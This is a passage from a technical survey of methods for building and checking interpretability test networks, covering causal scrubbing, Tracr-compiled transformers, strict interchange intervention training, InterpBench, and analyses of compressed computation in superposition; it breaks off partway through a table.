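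Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis in one run. The researcher replaces every component's activation with its value from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent for that component. A component that supposedly holds h gets its activation from an input with the same h, and a component that is supposedly idle can get its activation from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

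Scrubbing catches errors that appear only when several components change together. Suppose a model is labeled as holding h in one neuron, passing c directly from the input to the output, and leaving three other neurons idle. In fact, c reaches the output only through those three neurons. Each holds a copy, and the output uses the majority value. Swapping h matches the prediction on all 64 pairs. Swapping any one of the three "idle" neurons changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. Scrubbing replaces all three at once, so the output no longer depends on the base's c and is wrong in 37.5% of runs on average. Ablating everything outside the circuit would expose this error too, but scrubbing also checks that the h neuron's activations are interchangeable between inputs with the same h.

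Scrubbing can miss a label that makes too many distinctions, which an interchange intervention can catch. Suppose the h neuron is labeled as holding a, b and c in full. The only input equivalent to the base is then the base itself, so scrubbing replaces the neuron's activation with an identical one and the label passes. Interchange interventions show that the label is wrong. If it were correct, a swap would always transfer the source's entire answer, but it does so on only 40 of the 64 pairs.

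As Palumbo and colleagues point out, both methods in practice compare only outputs. A component that is labeled as storing h but stores a and b separately therefore passes both scrubbing and all 64 swaps. To catch that error, the designer has to search inside the component or compare its activations directly with the values expected under the label.

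## Organisms compiled from a program or trained to match one

A designer who can write the intended mechanism as a program can use that program to make the network. A compiler computes the network's weights from the program. Interchange intervention training adjusts an ordinary network until it responds to swaps of its internal activations as the program would respond to swaps of the matching variables. Both methods give the designer an alignment map before testing, but they leave different things to check.

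### From a line of RASP to an attention head

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation chooses which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Select and aggregate together act as an attention head. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

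Their main example is the program behind the network that Miller and colleagues relabelled. At each position, it computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the program produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | x | a | c | x |
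| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that prevs selects | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with the characters and their positions as the starting points.
2. It works out which values each variable could take, given the vocabulary and the maximum length.
3. It translates each operation separately. The first line of the program becomes an MLP layer, and the other two lines become one attention head.
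4. It assigns these parts to layers so that every variable is ready before another part needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

One set of weights in the attention head compares positions and gives a score of 1 to each position that `prevs` selects and 0 to the rest. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, which turns them into attention weights that add up to 1. A position with a score of 0 then gets e^−100 times the weight of a selected one, which is practically zero. At position 3, the head therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three positions. Another set of weights reads `is_x` at those positions and writes the average, (1 + 0 + 0)/3, into the dimension reserved for `frac_prevs`.

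*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related compiler that also handles loops, by using the same weights in every layer. One of its programs checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones by passing a running answer one position to the right at each layer. When a step depends on several variables, ALTA needs less space than Tracr because it stores only the rules the program needs, while Tracr stores a table of every combination of the variables' values.

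### What compiling leaves to check

If a program contains a mistake, the network compiled from it will too. For example, if the designer typed `<` instead of `<=` in the second line, the network would leave out the current character. A label copied from the program would still describe the network correctly, but one copied from the task description would not.

Such errors are likely when a language model writes the programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 RASP programs, some from GPT-4 and the rest written by hand. In a test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo produced a correct program for only 57, even with five attempts at each. It managed 96% when it could write in Python. Newer models may do better, but the checks are still useful:

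1. The program runs without errors.
2. It gives the same output as a handwritten Python function on 1,000 random inputs.
3. Tracr's own validator accepts it.
4. It compiles into weights without errors.
5. The compiled network gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

Testing a thousand inputs without a failure puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, and reusing the same inputs in the last step doesn't lower that bound for the program. Another option is to prove the program correct. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting. Tracr's programs would need a similar tool.

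The fifth step also tests numerical precision. Tracr approximates functions of continuous numbers by dividing the inputs into small ranges, so an output can be slightly off. ALTA includes an interpreter that runs the program without a network, and Shaw and colleagues guarantee only that its output matches the compiled network's up to numerical approximation. The designer should set a tolerance before comparing the two.

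Unused components need checking too. A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The x-counting program needs only two layers, but the compiled network has four, and the first and last do nothing. The residual stream also has separate dimensions for the letters a, b and c, although the program only needs to distinguish x from other characters. The label shouldn't list any of these unused parts.

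Compression can invalidate the alignment map. To make compiled networks more compact, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left the other weights fixed. They trained the matrix so that the compressed network would match the original's output at every layer and its final answers. The x-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

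A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The original network has a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single value. The compressed network may still compute each number's place and then move the number there, so a claim at that level of detail could still be true. To check it, the designer would have to write a new alignment map and test it with swaps.

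### Why compiled networks make unnatural test subjects

Before compression, a compiled network is much easier to interpret than a trained one. Each variable keeps its own dimensions throughout the network, so anyone can read its value from the activations, whereas features in trained networks often share dimensions. Networks compiled with Tracr also have no normalization, and their attention heads either select a position or ignore it.

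Gupta and colleagues compared the distributions of weights in one matrix on the x-counting task using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for a network trained with their strict method. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method that finds circuits by intervening on connections, on compiled and strictly trained networks for their 16 main tasks. On 11 of the tasks, ACDC recovered the compiled circuit's connections at least as well as the trained circuit's.

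Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. They therefore recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues agree that compiled networks are a minimum test, but say some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have. For example, a method designed to separate features that share dimensions has nothing to separate in a compiled network. So a method that fails on a compiled network may still be useful, and passing shows only that a method can handle an easy case.

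### Interchange intervention training

The DAS method in the previous section searches a network with fixed weights for the place where a variable is stored. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead choose the place first and train the weights until swaps there have the right effect. At each training step, they run an interchange intervention on both the network and the high-level model, then adjust the weights to bring the two outputs closer.

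Their smallest example computes p AND q. The first neuron, labelled p, holds 0.45p + 0.05q, and the second, labelled q, holds 0.05p + 0.5q. The network outputs "true" if the two activations sum to more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. Copying the first neuron's activation from the source input p = 1, q = 0 into the base input p = 0, q = 1 corresponds to setting p = 1 in the high-level model. That model then has p = 1 and q = 1, so it predicts "true", but the network's activations sum to only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false".

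Across both neurons and all pairs of inputs, 6 of the 32 swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. One update on the swap just described raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold to about 0.95. After this update, all 32 swaps succeed and the ordinary outputs stay correct.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, designers train on a sample of pairs and stop before the loss reaches zero, so they still have to measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs. The proof also covers only components with an assigned variable.

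ALTA offers another way to train a network to match a program, by supervising it on the program's intermediate values as well as its outputs. Shaw and colleagues found that this sometimes produces the intended algorithm where ordinary training fails. They also prove that if part of the program could be removed without changing any prediction on the training set, some of the compiled network's weights can change freely without affecting those predictions. For example, a training set of sums that never require a carry can't determine how a network carries, even if it includes every intermediate value. Interchange training has a similar limit, since it doesn't constrain how the network responds to situations that the training inputs and swaps never create.

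### 3x + 2 and the strictness loss

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem of unassigned components with the function 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The problem would arise if, for example, the aligned node held 3x + 2, the other two held x and −x, and the output were the sum of all three. The output would be right for every x because the two unaligned nodes cancel.

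| Node whose activation changes | Output for x = 1 after copying from x = 5 | Output if the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, holds 3x + 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Unaligned, holds x | 9 | 5 |
| Unaligned, holds −x | 1 | 5 |

Interchange training never touches the last two nodes, so it would accept this network. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which has three losses:

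- L_behaviour = Σ_b ℓ(N(b), H(b))
- L_interchange = Σ_b Σ_s ℓ(N(b; C ← s), H(b; V ← s))
- L_strictness = Σ_b Σ_s ℓ(N(b; U ← s), H(b))

The notation follows the IIA formula, and U stands for a component that has no variable. The function ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are, using cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers. The behaviour loss rewards correct answers, the interchange loss rewards the right response to swaps inside the circuit, and the strictness loss penalises any change in the answer after a swap outside it. For the main networks, Gupta and colleagues weighted the first two losses at 1 and the strictness loss between 0.4 and 10.

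Strict IIA measures success on the third loss:

strict IIA = (1/(|K||X|²)) Σ_U Σ_b Σ_s [N(b; U ← s) = N(b)]

K is the set of components outside the circuit, and |K| is the number of components in it. In the example above, if x takes ten values equally often, IIA is 100% but strict IIA is 10%, because a swap outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged only when the base and source are the same.

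The three losses still don't detect a constant contribution from an unaligned node. If the aligned node holds 3x and an unaligned node always holds 2, swaps can't reveal the unaligned node's contribution, but setting that node to zero can.

### How Gupta and colleagues verified InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues made 85 of them from Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They evaluated 16 of the program-based networks and the IOI network in detail, and added the other 69 later.

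For the program-based networks, the compiled network served as the high-level model. Each new network had up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads could be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in its own layer. In the IOI network, they assigned each step of the circuit to a whole layer, so the network's label doesn't identify individual heads.

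They trained the main networks on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on a validation set one-fifth that size. For comparison, they trained the same networks with plain interchange training, which omits the strictness loss. They then measured each component's effect, meaning how often the output became wrong when they replaced that component's activation with one from another input.

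On seven randomly chosen tasks, components outside the circuit had little effect in the compiled and strictly trained networks but consistently large effects in networks trained with plain interchange training. A second measure, based on the full output probability distribution, showed the same pattern on most of five randomly chosen classification tasks. Across all 16 tasks, several outside components had much larger effects after plain training than after strict training. Plain interchange training therefore produced networks with perfect IIA whose labels omitted components that affected the output.

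The detailed results for the 16 strictly trained networks depend on the type of ablation:

| What replaces the activation | Effect of components in the circuit | Effect of components outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from another input | 0% to 100%, and 100% for every component in 11 tasks | At most 9%, and at most 1% in 14 tasks |
| Average activation | 0% to 80% | At most 9%, and at most 1% in 14 tasks |
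| Zero | 0% to 98% | Up to 100%, and above zero in 8 tasks |

In the IOI network, the first kind of replacement changed 48% to 100% of answers when applied to a component in the circuit, and at most 0.1% when applied to one outside it.

These results are good overall, but the 9% is from the x-counting network, which had supposedly reached a strict IIA of 100%. Also, in the network that copies its input, replacing one circuit component's activation with its value on another input, or with its average, changed none of the outputs, while setting it to zero changed 34.6% of them. That component seems to supply only a constant, and a designer would miss this without testing the circuit's components separately.

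Gupta and colleagues suggest that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are not entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Constant contributions from components outside the circuit would explain much of the pattern, since the strictness loss allows them. Most of the outside components with large effects had activations that were small and varied little. This explanation fits especially well for the two networks that output fractions, where shifting the answer by 0.05 counts as an effect. In one of them, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs. But Gupta and colleagues also found outside components that fit this explanation less well, including an MLP in a word-counting network, and say that the role of these components is not well understood.

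If constants are the whole explanation, the label can correctly identify the components that carry information but omit some that the output needs. Designers using these networks should therefore limit the claim to the parts of the computation that vary with the input.

A harder test replaced every outside component at once with its average activation. The accuracy of the x-counting network fell to 0%, and that of the other fraction network to 52.5%. Seven of the 14 classification networks fell below 90%, the lowest to 63.2%. Gupta and colleagues point out that numerical outputs are sensitive to small errors and that changing many activations at once can put a network in a state it never normally enters. When they allowed errors of up to 0.25, the x-counting network's accuracy rose to 84.1%, but 0.25 is a large error because the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1. Sensitivity to small errors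 is also unlikely to explain the classification results, because a small numerical error usually doesn't change a category.

### Testing a network on its training criterion

A strictly trained network passes interchange tests because its designer trained it until it did. A high score on new validation inputs is evidence that the network responds correctly to new inputs of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about how the network responds to interventions that were not part of training.

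In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe how a network could exploit the original strictness loss, which swaps one outside component at a time and leaves the rest intact. Two outside heads could perform the same computation, and a later layer could learn to ignore whichever one had been swapped. The three copies of c in the causal scrubbing example would pass for the same reason. To discourage this, they include each outside component in the swap with a probability of 50%, so training often disrupts several at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 later networks.

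They also found that the original code measured IIA for only one component per validation batch, so a rare failure could go unnoticed. Their version tests every aligned component. With stricter training, many of the later InterpBench networks score just under 100%. For example, the network that counts each token's occurrences reached an IIA of 99.92% and a strict IIA of 99.62%.

To break the circularity, the designer needs tests that the training never rewarded:

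| Test | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Resample all outside components together from one source input | Outside components that cover for each other |
| Set outside components to zero | Constant contributions |
| Read the aligned component's activation and compare it with the program's value | A component that holds a variable's inputs but not the variable |
| Use inputs unlike the training data | A mechanism that works only on the training distribution |
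| Recover a program from the weights without using the label | A mechanism that nobody listed |

The first test is a useful follow-up to the drops in accuracy above. Averaged activations can combine into a state that no input produces, while activations from one source input are consistent with each other. If accuracy is still low with activations from one source input, the circuit is probably missing something.

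*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) makes the last test more practical. Its method rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP program, then uses interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. For small transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training, the method often found simple programs. Like interchange training, it relies on interventions, so the two aren't fully independent, but it doesn't start from the designer's program. If it recovered a program from an InterpBench network that differed from the designer's, the designer would have a specific alternative to test.

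As with the earlier checks, a second network trained to follow a rival program is a good control. Networks trained with plain interchange training already serve as such a control for the node-effect tests, which showed large effects outside the circuit in those networks.

Scoring the same intervention in several ways adds less evidence than it seems to. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that discovery methods had found in InterpBench networks, using three measures of how well each circuit preserved behaviour. In 3,019 of 45,267 comparisons (7%), the circuit that scored higher on all three did worse on a held-out measure of recovery.

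The training criterion can also affect which interpretability methods do well. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their strictly trained networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% on both accuracies. ACDC, which uses interventions, beat two methods that rely on gradients and did about as well as a third that averages gradients over several points. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks, and might change on networks with the same circuits and ordinary gradients.

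### Later networks and labels

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted networks with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common in language models and make the models harder to interpret. They wrote circuits for four simple tasks, including two about brackets, and trained several circuits into one network so that they shared an MLP layer. They hoped that sharing would make the neurons polysemantic but ran out of time to check. The circuits have been tested, but the layer could still be using separate neurons for each task.

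Mueller and colleagues used all three losses to train their MIB network, which also implements the simplified IOI circuit. The final training run took 70 hours on one H100 GPU, while most of the InterpBench networks took one to eight hours on a less powerful GPU.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 InterpBench networks to test explanations of what components do. They labelled the roles of 163 components by following the alignment map back to the RASP source. Language-model agents then had to work out these roles by experiment. The best agent picked the correct category, out of five broad ones, for 79% of components, but the highest score for a written description was 0.59 out of 1.

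Khan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor test plans and faulty code. But their labels describe the program, not measurements of the trained network. Interchange training constrains only what a swap does, so a component could store its variable's inputs and combine them later, as BERT did with pairs of words. An agent that correctly reported this would lose marks. Labels for attention heads also don't describe how a head works, because Gupta and colleagues trained whole heads without constraining their internal parts.

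A similar ambiguity affects scores for finding edges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three discovery methods on the 16 main networks and found that 72% to 81% of the methods' errors were missed edges. The methods may be too cautious, or some labels may include components that supply only a constant, as the label for the copying network seems to. A method that looks for information about the input is right to leave out the edges of such a component, but its score still drops. Resampling the missed edges one at a time, and then together, would help distinguish between these explanations.

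Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied strict training to 30 more TracrBench candidates and kept only the 8 that passed their reconstruction check. Strict training evidently can't be relied on for every program, so a designer should expect to discard some networks. The team then trained another neural network to recognise circuit edges, using 25 networks with known circuits. Its median score on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5.

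Label quality matters even more for this kind of method because it learns from the labels directly. If strict training regularly leaves the same kind of component out of the circuit, the method can learn to leave it out too. The held-out labels come from the same procedure, so the method would score better for repeating the mistake. Testing it on networks whose circuits come from a different source, such as compiled networks, would show whether it has learned to find circuits or to reproduce the errors of one labelling procedure.

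## Comparing a freely trained organism with a hand-built reference

Interchange intervention training fixes the location of each variable before training starts. A network trained only on inputs and correct outputs has no planned locations to test, and designers often infer the intended mechanism indirectly, from the network performing better than it could without that mechanism. A reference network makes this inference easier to check. The designer sets the reference network's weights by hand or with a compiler such as Tracr so that it uses the intended mechanism, then compares it with the trained network.

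### What the designer can compare

Loss, the average error that training tries to reduce, is the easiest thing to compare. The designer compares the trained network's loss with the reference's loss and with the lowest loss a network can reach without the intended mechanism. If the trained network comes close to the reference and does far better than the network without the mechanism, it probably shares some advantage with the reference. But another mechanism could reach the same loss, and the comparison means little if the network without the intended mechanism is weaker than it could be.

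The pattern of errors gives more detail than accuracy alone. Two networks that each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly may fail on the same questions, or they may fail on different ones and disagree on up to 10% of them all. If they make the same unusual mistakes, they are more likely to share a mechanism.

The designer can also check whether the trained network contains the intermediate values that the reference computes at each step. The two networks may store a value in different forms, so the designer needs a translation between them and has to limit how much it can compute, as with Palumbo and colleagues' conditions.

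Comparing weights takes some preparation, because different weights can compute the same function. One example is a network that computes the absolute value of x with two ReLU neurons, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

- Hand-built: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- Trained: |x| = 0.5 × ReLU(−2x) + 4 × ReLU(0.25x)

Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weight and halving its output weight doesn't change a network's output, and neither does reordering the neurons, so equivalent networks can have very different weights. Here the input weights are (1, −1) in the first network and (−2, 0.25) in the second, with a cosine similarity of −0.79. The networks become identical if the designer rescales every input weight to a size of 1, adjusts the output weights to compensate, and swaps the two trained neurons. With 50 neurons there are about 3 × 10^64 possible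 orders, so the designer has to pair up neurons by similarity instead of trying every order.

A transplant moves part of one network into the other. If the designer puts the trained neurons in front of the hand-built output weights without rescaling, the network outputs 0.75 for x = 3 and 6 for x = −3. After rescaling, it outputs 3 for both. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ unless the designer has first aligned the two networks. Even then, the transplant may fail because the trained parts depend on small details of each other.

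### The compressed-computation testbed

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced APD, a method that splits a network's weights into parts, ideally so that any one input needs only a few of them. To test it on a network whose neurons each help with several functions, they trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. For each of 100 inputs, x_i, the correct output was x_i + ReLU(x_i). The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and most were zero at any one time.

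A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The 50 ReLU neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the matrix's transpose then maps the stream to 100 outputs. Only the neurons' weights are trained. The residual stream already carries each x_i to its output, so the neurons seem to need to compute only ReLU(x_i).

Without sharing, the network could give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the average squared error is

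½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.1667

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. The other half of the functions have no error, so the average is 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06, and it handled all 100 inputs about equally well, using several neurons for each. It therefore seemed to be performing computation in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons by sharing neurons between functions that are rarely needed together.

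Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on inputs being rare than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. They still listed the network as one of three with known "ground truth mechanisms", and reported that APD had recovered those mechanisms with a small error.

Part of the ground truth was uncertain. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied a newer method to the same network. Both it and APD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each input. For the weights leading out of the neurons, APD found about 100 parts, but the newer method found a single part that made up the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right. They came to favour the newer one, partly because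 it matched the network's computations more closely and partly because they thought a badly chosen setting had misled APD. Their reasons are sensible, but they used the methods' results to help decide the correct answer for the output weights, so those weights can't serve as an independent test of either method.

### Where the advantage came from

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a more basic problem, in what the neurons have to compute. Let E be the random matrix, x the list of 100 inputs, and n(x) what the neurons contribute to the outputs. The residual stream contributes EᵀEx, so the network's output is

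EᵀEx + n(x)

If the 100 directions were exactly perpendicular, EᵀE would be the identity matrix, I, and the stream would deliver x unchanged. They are only nearly perpendicular. Writing M = I − EᵀE for the discrepancy, the output becomes x − Mx + n(x). Setting this equal to the correct answer, x + ReLU(x), gives

n(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The neurons therefore also have to cancel the interference between directions. For example, suppose the first input is 1, the others are 0, and the first two directions overlap by 0.03, which is typical for random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The stream delivers 1 to the first output and 0.03 to the second. The correct outputs are 2 and 0, so the neurons have to add 1 to the first and subtract 0.03 from the second.

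Each correction is only 0.03, but each active input requires 99 of them. Together they add about 0.033 to the average squared size of what the neurons have to produce, compared with 0.167 for the ReLU terms. A network that computed 50 functions exactly and ignored the corrections would have a loss of about 0.117, so the 0.0833 baseline is for a different task from the one the network was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues note that this baseline holds only for M = 0 and that the solution without sharing would need adjusting for other values of M.

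They rebuilt the network as a single layer of 50 neurons, with no residual stream, and trained it directly on y = ReLU(x) + Mx. It reproduced the original results and let them change M without changing the ReLU task. A matrix of random numbers gave a similar advantage, and a random symmetric matrix matched the original almost exactly. With M = 0, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. If the network had been computing 100 ReLU functions in superposition, it should have kept its advantage after M was removed.

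They then varied the standard deviation of the random entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose. If the network merely tolerated the mixing, its loss should have been lowest without any.

The original claim could still have been right if the mixing helped training find a solution that shares neurons but wasn't the reason the solution worked. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on labels without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the 0.0833 level. Because this second stage started from the supposedly better solution, the difficulty of finding that solution can't explain the result.

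The weights suggest why mixing lowers the loss even though it gives the network more to do. M scales certain combinations of the inputs, called its eigenvectors, each by its own factor. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read from and write to the 50 eigenvectors with positive factors, and that how well the network preserves the eigenvectors drops sharply at around the fiftieth. Without mixing, all 100 functions matter equally, so ignoring half of them adds a lot to the loss. Mixing makes some combinations matter more than others, so 50 neurons can probably reduce the loss by covering the most important ones.

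To test their account, Bhagat and colleagues built a reference without training it. They factored M into two matrices, one with no negative entries, and used these as the input and output weights. The reference's loss was below 0.0833 for some sizes of M, and it rose and fell in a similar way to the trained network's. But it never got as low as the trained network's loss, and fewer of the reference's weights were close to zero. The experiments on M are strong evidence against the original label. The replacement label is incomplete, because the reference built from it doesn't match the trained network, and Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully worked out the mechanism.

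Their comparison was more successful for networks trained on dense inputs, where each input is active at least 20% of the time. These networks gave about half the inputs a neuron each and produced a roughly constant output for the others. A constant lowers the loss more when inputs are active more often. If an input is always active, its ReLU averages 0.25, and outputting that number cuts the loss on an ignored function from 0.167 to 0.104. If the input is active 2% of the time, the best constant lowers the loss by less than 1%. A hand-built network that did the same matched or beat the trained networks on labels without mixing. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which hid that training produces two kinds of solution.

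APD and its successor may still have described the weights correctly, since the network does respond to all 100 inputs and each input may well have its own part in the input weights. But a benchmark that labelled the network "100 ReLU functions in superposition" would have rewarded any method that reported those functions and penalised one that reported the role of M.

### Repairing the testbed with a different loss

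Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried to make the network do what its builders intended. Heimersheim had worked on both the original testbed and its critique. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and confirmed that a network trained on squared error still learned half the functions and ignored the others. They then trained it on the average fourth power of the error.

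The power used in the loss can change which solution training favours. Suppose a network can either compute one of two functions exactly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The first option has an average loss of 0.5 whether the error is squared or raised to the fourth power. The second has an average loss of 0.56 with squared error, so training favours ignoring a function, but 0.32 with the fourth power, so training favours sharing.

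The change made the errors much more even across the 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the error across functions by its mean. A network that computes half the functions perfectly and misses the rest equally has a ratio of 1. Training on squared error gave 0.999, while raising the error to the power of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. With these higher powers, 50 neurons handled 100 functions almost equally well with no mixing to exploit, so the functions had to be sharing neurons.

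Each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An input's weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 for the others. When a single input has the value 1, the neurons in its codeword have activations of about 0.34, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The output weights convert this pattern back into a value for that input. They are nearly a scaled copy of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing those weights (cosine similarity 0.996).

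Codewords overlap, so an active input leaks into the outputs for other inputs that share its neurons. The network limits the leakage by shrinking all its outputs. When only one input is active and it is positive, the network returns about 0.81 times the correct value, and this fraction is nearly the same for every input.

To check that the choice of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced on its codeword neurons and placed them on another input's codeword neurons. They did this for every pair with codewords of equal length, and the largest output always belonged to the second input. This is good evidence about the output weights, although the test checks only which output is largest, not its value. We would also expect this result from the finding that the output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the two pieces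 of evidence overlap.

The harder test was to rebuild the network from the description. They wrote the codewords as a table B of ones and zeros, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and set

W_in = aB + b(1 − B)

W_out = c × (pseudoinverse of W_in)

Here a is the weight inside a codeword, b is the weight outside it, and c scales the output. With the trained network's codewords and the best values of these three numbers, the loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. But the description also includes the 5,000 entries of B. To find out how much those entries matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced them with codewords of their own.

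| Network | Loss compared with the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords: equal lengths, equal use of neurons, small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random codewords with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal lengths and equal use of neurons, overlaps left alone | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, overlaps left alone | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant offset for the others | About 26 |
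| Half the functions exact, the others ignored | About 28 |

The fourth power in the loss magnifies these ratios. If all errors grew by the same factor, a loss ratio of 28 would mean errors 2.3 times as large, and a ratio of 1.13 would mean errors about 3% larger. The reference is still much closer to the trained network than the networks without superposition are. Bhagat and colleagues' reference never came this close on sparse inputs.

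The remaining gap comes from details of the weights. Letting each input weight take its own value, while keeping the pseudoinverse, lowers the ratio to 1.05. Keeping the three-number input weights and training only the output weights gives a ratio of 1.06. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller input weights within those codewords, which explains about 67% of the variation in these weights. But the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so something else also makes them vary.

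Swapping hand-built parts into a trained network can make the description look worse than it is. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the trained input weights and replaced only the output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse, the ratio was 1.15, slightly worse than when they replaced both sets of weights with the three-number version. A network trained from the start with its output weights tied to the pseudoinverse reached 1.05. They conclude that the trained input weights had adapted to the original output weights, and that a pseudoinverse is nearly as good when the input weights can adapt to it.

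They plan to use the network as ground truth for methods such as APD. The evidence supports a label made up of the codewords and the near-inverse, but not an explanation of every weight. The codewords in the label have to come from the particular network being tested, because designed codewords work about as well as trained ones, so the loss doesn't show which codewords a network uses. For networks of other sizes, including one with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, they checked only that the errors were spread across the functions, so a designer using one of those networks would have to repeat the tests of the mechanism.

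They also trained a version that kept the original random embedding, because features that don't line up with single inputs are a harder test for decomposition methods. Its codewords were as long as before, the transplant test succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the three-number ratio was again 1.13.

### Two ways to memorise a name

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim derived their reference from the trained weights. In a smaller experiment, researchers designed the reference first, and the trained network used a mechanism they hadn't considered. The task was to decide whether a first name and a last name belonged to the same person, from a list of eight famous athletes.

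The hand-built network has six neurons, and each athlete is assigned to three of them. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes, adds 1 if the last name does, and subtracts 1, so it fires only when both names belong to its athletes. The network adds up the neurons' activations, subtracts 2.5, and outputs "famous" if the result is positive. A correct pair activates three neurons. A mixed pair activates at most two, because no two athletes have the same three neurons. This is computation in superposition, since every neuron helps to recognise four athletes.

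A network with six neurons, trained on the same task, learned two mechanisms. A couple of its neurons detected famous pairs, as in the hand-built design. Others worked in pairs to detect wrong combinations. Each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score, so the scores of a correct pair cancel. One neuron fires if the total is positive and the other if it is negative, and either one causes the answer "not famous".

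To see this mechanism on its own, the researchers built a second reference with only two neurons. Here both references process a correct pair, Peyton Manning, and a mixed one, Peyton Ruth:

| | Peyton Manning | Peyton Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: neurons that fire | 1, 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 |
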